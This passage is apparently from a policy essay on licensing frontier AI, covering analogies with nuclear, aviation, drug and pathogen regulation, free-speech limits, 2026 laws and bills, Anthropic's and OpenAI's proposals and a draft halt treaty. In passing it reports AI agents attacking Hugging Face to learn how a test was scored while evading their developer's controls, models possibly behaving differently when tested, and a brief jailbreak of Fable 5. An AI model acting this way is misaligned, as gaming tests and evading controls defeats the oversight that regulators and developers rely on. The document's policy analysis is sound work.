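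On present evidence, a hunter would probably fail. It would sometimes get unclear instructions, which partly caused what agents did in AISI's July runs. Anderljung and colleagues propose that a developer who can't confidently reduce a model's severe risks should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. Under their scheme, a model with some severe risks and some safe uses could go to vetted customers under close monitoring. A version of Warden that worked only on its owner's machines might qualify for that.

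A regulator should also compare the hunter with the alternatives. Anderljung and colleagues say that the decision to deploy a model should consider its benefits and society's defences. If hospitals could get most of the protection from faster repairs and good backups, a small risk from Warden would be hard to justify. If a rogue AI was already spreading and nothing else had worked, the same risk might be acceptable.

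### Nuclear materials, aircraft, drugs and pathogens

Supporters of licensing often cite industries where it seems to work, such as nuclear power. In the United States, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it, and inspectors keep checking it afterwards. Nuclear materials are also easier to control because, although uranium ore is fairly common, enriching it for a weapon takes specialised plants that are hard to hide. Chips are a similar bottleneck while a model is being trained. Once training ends, however, the weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the kind of stock count that can reveal stolen uranium would find nothing missing.

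The FAA approves an aircraft's design once and then approves the manufacturer to build copies of it. This works because the copies behave like the aircraft the FAA tested, and because investigators have spent decades learning why aircraft crash. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

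Part of what makes aircraft certification work also applies to AI, because copies of a model are identical and testing one reveals something about all of them. But users give the copies different tools and instructions, developers keep changing the model, and the record of past accidents is short. A wing also bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, while a model may behave differently under test, and AISI can't yet tell when its agents detect that their targets are real.

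Drug approval grew out of the 1937 poisoning. The manufacturer had tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and smell. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe. Such trials can start with a few volunteers, and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

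In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, likened a possible approval process for advanced AI to the FDA's, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), though the White House later seemed to soften its position. In *An FDA for AI?*, Ezell and Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, doubt that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI. They find it hard to define the regulated product, and they add that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms, which may also spread from one place to another. Unlike a bad drug, which harms the people who take it, a bad agent in a trial with ten volunteers could harm people outside the trial.

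The American rules for dangerous pathogens come closest to a licence to build. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept security checks and inspections. The rules apply to laboratory research, long before there is a product to sell. They work because the government can list the germs and a laboratory needs a physical sample to work with. Frontier AI is also dangerous at the research stage, and few organisations develop it, but nobody can yet write an equivalent list of AI systems. Licensing would be easier for hunters, because a company knows when it is building one.

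### Code, weights and free speech

An American licence for AI would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that treated encryption software, including his program Snuffle, as a weapon and required a licence to export it. He argued that the government was making him ask permission to share an academic idea, and a district court agreed. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which only tells a machine what to do, and did not extend the protection to object code. The case ended before it reached the Supreme Court, and it doesn't bind other courts.

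Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, because people don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. Training algorithms are more likely to count as speech, since engineers write them in readable languages and universities teach them. Opponents could reply that a language model exists to produce expression, so its function can't be separated from its speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

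If the courts did protect weights as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Mark and Scher say that a licensing scheme would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that the government would have to justify any refusal. This last condition is hard to reconcile with drug approval and safety cases, which require the company to prove that its product is safe. A court might let the government require evidence from the company, as long as the government then had to defend a refusal. If it didn't, the developer would benefit from the usual uncertainty about whether a new frontier model is safe.

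The standard also depends on what the rule restricts. A ban on models that explain how to make biological weapons targets the content of speech, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A rule that an agent must not enter a computer without permission mostly restricts conduct and should be easier to defend. Writing in 2025, Mark and Scher were somewhat reassured by a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful methods without requiring proof of an imminent attack, but they worried that judges would find loss of control too abstract. The government could now cite Hugging Face as a concrete example.

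The Constitution also affects the choice among the three control points. According to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment does not cover hardware, so a permit for a data centre would be the safest option in court, although the regulator would learn the least about the model from it. A ban on publishing weights would be more open to challenge. A rule against training without a licence, which applies before anyone has published anything, probably carries a legal risk between the two.

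### What approval would cost

No American agency has clear authority to license frontier models, and since a 2022 decision on power plants, the Supreme Court has required explicit permission from Congress for rules of great economic importance. Even with a new law, the agency would be slow to issue rules. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 for public comment, and up to 90 for a second review. The total is up to 240 days, not including the time to write the rule. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time.

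They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. This would help the agency keep up, but the procedures let outsiders find mistakes and object to favours for particular companies. It might be safer to exempt only urgent technical updates, such as a new test, and keep the full process for decisions about who needs a licence.

The Center for Data Innovation accepts that AI's hacking abilities are a legitimate worry but considers approval before release the wrong response. Delay does harm defenders. If a company has to wait six months for permission to sell a tool that finds security flaws, its customers keep those flaws six months longer, while attackers with unlicensed tools don't have to wait. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government intervention, share some of this concern, warning that rushed or heavy rules could burden AI safety research and fix requirements in law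 before anyone knows which ones work.

Wheeler's objection comes from running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He found licensing an imprecise way to regulate. The government had expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. He would keep the proposal's behavioural standards and specialised regulator, and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI. This would deal with fraud and fake videos better than licensing would, but standards that focus on a product's effects offer less protection against an unreleased agent escaping during a developer's test.

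Supporters can cite *Certified Safe*, which argues that dangerous abilities take large investments, so the regulator would need to approve only a small number of models. It also argues that approval would force companies to share what they know about these models. This is plausible for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less so for agents that someone builds by modifying a published one.

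How much a licence would reduce the risk depends on the quality of the tests, and Smith described such testing in 2024 as a science in its infancy. A regulator could begin with provisional licences, modelled on another FAA practice that lets experimental aircraft fly for testing under special restrictions before anyone has shown that they are fit for ordinary use. A developer with a provisional licence could test a defensive agent in an isolated network with inspectors present, but could not use it elsewhere. The regulator would learn from the results which requirements predict safe behaviour before it had to apply them to a full licence.

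## What governments and companies have adopted or proposed

In early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required a developer to get permission before training an AI model. California made large developers publish safety plans, and the European Commission could demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market. Congress had discussed stronger powers but had not enacted them. The table includes laws, proposals and one emergency order that the American government later lifted.

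| Instrument | Who it covers | What it requires or can block | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers training above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety plans and incident reports; no power to block | State attorney general, through the courts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California's | State oversight office and attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
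| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment and testing; can block availability in the EU | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Export-control directive | Anthropic | Blocked foreign nationals' access to two models | US Commerce Department | Issued on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in tiers by size | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | An under secretary of commerce | Sent to committee in July 2026 |
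| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Can block release | Federal government, with a challenge in court | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside auditors; no power to block | The companies | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Can block release or use in three kinds of emergency | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |
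| Anthropic's five principles | American frontier developers | Can block training, internal use and release | Government, through an administrative process | Proposed on 30 November 2026 |

### Laws on the books

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they find in their own internal use of models, so the law partly covers the period before release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company could still build a hunter like Warden and comply with SB 53, as long as it published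 its plan and followed it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois has a similar bill, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists all three as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy for its real decisions. If he is right, a state official who reads the SB 53 framework may learn little about what the company will do when a model fails a test.

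The European Union's AI Act goes further and, according to Business Standard, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" to assess and reduce those risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this notice may arrive before training has finished. However, the provider doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the notice requirement is not a licensing system.

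The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. These powers cover models on the European market, so they would probably not apply to an agent that an American company trained and used only in Texas.

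### Eighteen days in June

The American government's most forceful action against a frontier model relied on export controls, the rules that keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards against uses such as hacking, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Fable 5 had gone on general release three days earlier, while Mythos 5 had gone to far fewer customers.

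The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Export law can apply to them because it treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

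A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The directive cited "national security authorities", and Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a specific statute.

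The letter did not explain the danger either. Anthropic understood from conversations that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method was mainly to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

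Such a request is plainly dual-use. If Anthropic's account is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while leaving attackers several others that would do the same job. But Anthropic had an interest in defending its product, and the government may have known more than it told the company. An official who has seen a small bypass might reasonably fear a larger one, since Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly.

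The process behind the June order is easier to criticise. Even in an emergency, courts normally expect the government to give its reasons and hear the other side soon after it acts. Anthropic received only a letter without details and some verbal evidence. Relations were already poor because the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Written reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether the order had anything to do with that dispute.

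Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that nobody could release a frontier model if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

The shutdown showed that a single order can affect many customers. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its patching routine would have lost access to the model that evening. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for software that called the two models indirectly, such as a programming tool that automatically switched to the newest version.

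The order restricted who could use the models and did not mention training. It could still have slowed training, because a laboratory uses its best model to help develop the next one, and foreign researchers would have had to stop using it. Export controls therefore give the government some influence over builders without a licensing law, though this influence depends on the staff's nationality and has little to do with how dangerous their work is.

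### Two bills and an accord

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later step as of 9 September.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) summarises the bill from its sponsors' description. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials could change as the technology develops, with heavier duties for larger developers. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering risk thresholds, model weight security, incident response and deployment decisions. They would also have to report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could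 choose to receive those reports. The very largest would have to hire independent verification organisations to assess their safety practices continuously.

An under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the auditing organisations. A developer could have to hire a licensed auditor without being licensed itself. Licensing auditors would give the government some control over the quality of inspections and would stop a company from hiring an unqualified friend, but it would give the government much weaker control over who builds AI systems.

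Much of what the auditors found would stay private because the bill exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), though the regulator would get unredacted copies. There is a good reason for this with a hunter such as Warden, since a report on how its controls fail would help anyone planning to steal it. But the exemption would also make it hard for journalists and rival experts to tell whether the regulator had ignored a bad report.

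*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. It relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to that account, the bill was being negotiated by John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

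The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and who should run the safety tests was also in dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. No text had appeared by 14 September. The reported power is over release, so the draft might not cover internal use before release, which the EU's rules also mostly miss.

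While these talks went on, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could leave just when compliance became most burdensome. The accord may still matter if auditors find faults that embarrass a company's directors, and it establishes practices that a later law could make compulsory.

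### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* attributes the details to three people with knowledge of the effort. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

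A block would take several steps.

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, examines the company and its models. The company may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. Commerce decides whether to ask for an order stopping the model.
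4. A judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., decides whether to grant it.

The draft explicitly bars any other department or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. If the draft's process had been the government's only option in June, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 might soon cause a billion dollars in damage, and a demonstration with a few known flaws would hardly have been enough.

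SB 53 uses the same thresholds to define a catastrophic risk. In the California law they determine what a company must plan for, which it can do long before anything goes wrong, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may act. The word "imminent" in the draft makes them much harder to meet. The draft would probably not have allowed a judge to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after OpenAI's staff had found the message board. Those agents were evading their developer's controls, which is one of the three causes, but they did far less than a billion dollars of damage and injured nobody.

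The procedure would also be slow. An evaluator who finished on a Monday could wait until Thursday to report an imminent risk, and Commerce would then have to prepare its case. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in much less time than that. The procedure would work better against a company's plan to release a dangerous model next month than against an agent that is already spreading.

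Requiring a judge, as Anthropic proposes, prevents officials from using the power against a company just because it displeased the president. Under the Senate draft, as reported, the government acts first and the company goes to court afterwards. If a case took 30 days under either proposal, the developer of a harmless model would lose 30 days of sales under the Senate draft, while a dangerous model could stay in use for 30 days under Anthropic's unless the judge issued a temporary order.

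The list of causes also doesn't fully cover dangers from the government itself. If a president used Warden against the courts, that might count as a cyberattack, but Commerce is the only department that could ask a judge to stop it, and it answers to the president.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. One difference is that the draft would require evaluators only to register with the government, while the bill would require auditors to get a licence, which officials could refuse to those who aren't competent.

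The draft is also narrower than Anthropic had publicly asked for. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June. As The Decoder describes it, the framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It called for outside testing in four areas. The draft's list of causes omits the fourth, automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under the framework, an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The framework's spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested and has the same weakness with small companies.

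Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law. Its draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. The two positions are compatible only if the draft counts as a strong law, and Bullock's comparison is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Anthropic's statement of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive soon asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks developers can make the risks very small through careful choices, but that the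 current period is dangerous enough to justify slowing down.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports proposed controls under which a company would assess a new frontier model's alignment and security, and how well people could monitor it, before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the model, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. This is close to requiring a licence to build, but a developer could apparently begin unless stopped.

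These principles also differ from the October draft, which leaves the decision to a judge and overrides some state laws. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and states to be free to go further in most areas. He adds that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Lawmakers who received both might fairly ask which one Anthropic would support if they could pass only one.

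Amodei also announced steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. According to Mathur, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

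Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a stronger successor without human involvement. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says this isn't possible yet but may be soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

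A waiting period has more effect as research gets faster. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build a new model once the previous one can help. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 114 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 190. If AI later cuts the building time to ten days, the cycles become 24 and 100 days. The 90-day wait would then keep the company at its original pace of one model every 100 days, while the 14-day wait would let it go more than four times as fast. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's effect, because the previous model can continue research during the wait.

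METR's findings suggest that this acceleration has begun. In November it reported that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, says METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. It also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, without which outsiders can't check the estimate.

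Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down a little when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might lie between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The longer wait that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is long enough for a regulator to do something, although Häggström would still want development to stop.

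### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

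OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). Perplexity falls as predictions improve, from 4 when a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 to 2 when it gives each a probability of 1/2.

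The measure is attractive because it is a single number that falls steadily as models improve. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The measure could also miss dual-use risks, since a company could retrain a model to hunt other agents without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

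Before developers pass the first threshold, OpenAI wants them to show that people can still monitor what their models do. That condition is more useful here. Investigators could work out why agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasoning. A hunter whose reasoning nobody could follow would be much harder to trust, even if it scored well.

The statement doesn't propose a law or say who would check that companies kept to the limits. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the companies is that Amodei wants the state to decide, while OpenAI relies on standards shared among developers. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although the pause hurt the company and it didn't know whether others were following comparable standards. Shared rules would ease that problem only if companies could tell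 who was breaking them.

### The charge of self-interest

Both companies would have to obey the rules they propose, but they might also gain from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also noted that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had responded to Amodei's earlier essay in September by saying that developers should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

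Anthropic's June framework would exempt companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in AI research spending, so small start-ups would not need lawyers to comply with it. The burden would fall on the companies Anthropic has most reason to fear, those about to reach the frontier and join the club Le Pogam describes.

Some critics think the delay was an accident that Anthropic presented as restraint. One post quoted by Freedom Bunker accuses the company of missing its schedule and then asking lawmakers to make its competitors wait. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October, and described it as a step to protect the model's weights from theft. This is better evidence than the essay alone, because companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus. But it is still the company's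 own explanation, and the model could easily have been late even if the security problem was real.

A compulsory wait could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on its position in the race and the wording of the law. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, it delays the leader but not its competitors, so Anthropic would lose if it were ahead and gain if it were behind. A leader 90 days ahead that had to wait 75 days could lose most of its advantage. If every large developer had to wait after each new model, the order would change less. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so these details would matter a great deal to all of them.

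Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion column, argues that the organisations likely to evaluate AI companies come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The column asserts this more than it proves it, but the concern would remain even with different evaluators, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, many of their staff have worked with developers, and Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its own evaluator. Requiring a public body to choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers would address much of this objection.

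Thezvi, who wants strict regulation, doubts the inspections for a different reason. He says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have secrets to protect. He also expects that a developer trying to game a risk report would succeed. His criticism and Le Pogam's can both be right, because a rule might be too weak to make Warden safe and still expensive enough to discourage a new competitor.

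David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic. The challenge is fair, but Amodei's answer wouldn't settle whether a regulator should have the power to block a model. His motives deserve less attention than the clauses on who must comply, who chooses the inspectors and whether a company can suspend its own promises.

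### The next Congress

If the current Congress doesn't pass the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. If that includes the Senate, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them decide which bills advance, and Klobuchar's demand for government testing may carry more weight.

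A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", although his administration cut off all customers' access to two models in June.

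## Bans for everyone and how long limits can hold

The bills before Congress assume that someone will keep building frontier models, and differ over who may stop a particular model. Some people think nobody should build the most capable systems, at least for now. They argue that no builder can reliably control such a system, so allowing only careful builders doesn't help. They also argue that a builder who did control it would have more power than the public should trust anyone with.

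Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this position into a draft treaty of 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

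The drafters argue that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it will act in a new situation, because developers train it by adjusting billions or trillions of weights instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Developers haven't solved easier problems either, such as stopping users from getting round safeguards or models from cheating on their tasks. In a later example, agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. The drafters think licensing doesn't solve this because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

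Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and most respondents evidently gave a lower figure. But someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might still want a halt if little would be lost by halting and everyone complied.

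The harder question is whether everyone would observe a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to lead a coalition that eventually covers the world, but they admit that the political will for this does not exist.

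### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

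The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of its day. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because setting it too high could be disastrous. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

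People could keep using existing models. Companies could build AI for particular jobs, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate. The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it judged safe, including self-driving cars and medical technology.

Enforcement depends on supervising chips, but anyone could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, without supervision. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed, a cluster that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Someone using it to break the ban would need about two years to train a model at the banned level of 10^24 FLOP.

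Owners of anything larger would have 120 days to place it in a declared facility. They would keep their chips, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure the power supply, or rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched. If these measures weren't convincing enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

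New chips are easier to track than chips already in use, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 chips is therefore well below the size that they are confident inspectors could find.

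If someone reported a hidden data centre, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty partly compensates for this by relying on each country's intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

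### Limits on research

Limiting chips alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on making AI chips more powerful or efficient. If the treaty's officials banned a line of research outright, countries could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach it. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they don't see how a halt could last without one.

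Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and be based in organisations that used to do AI research. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but the drafters accept that it would miss a small team working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers.

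The treaty's compute rules also leave a dual-use gap. Without needing approval, a company could use 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train an existing open-weight model to hunt other agents, which would take 16 H100s less than four days. The drafters wanted to prevent superintelligence, and in August 2025 they judged that running existing models was not obviously dangerous in that respect. Since then, agents have taken over a hardened simulated network, and METR has linked part of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. A government adopting the treaty now would have to decide which existing models people could still run, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring their use to be much harder than monitoring training.

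The halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment research had succeeded for years and governments had dealt with misuse and concentration of power. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and the equipment for making more. If a country secretly worked towards superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Treaty members would promise not to retaliate for a proportionate attack of this kind.

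### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They doubt that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would forbid and no state could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

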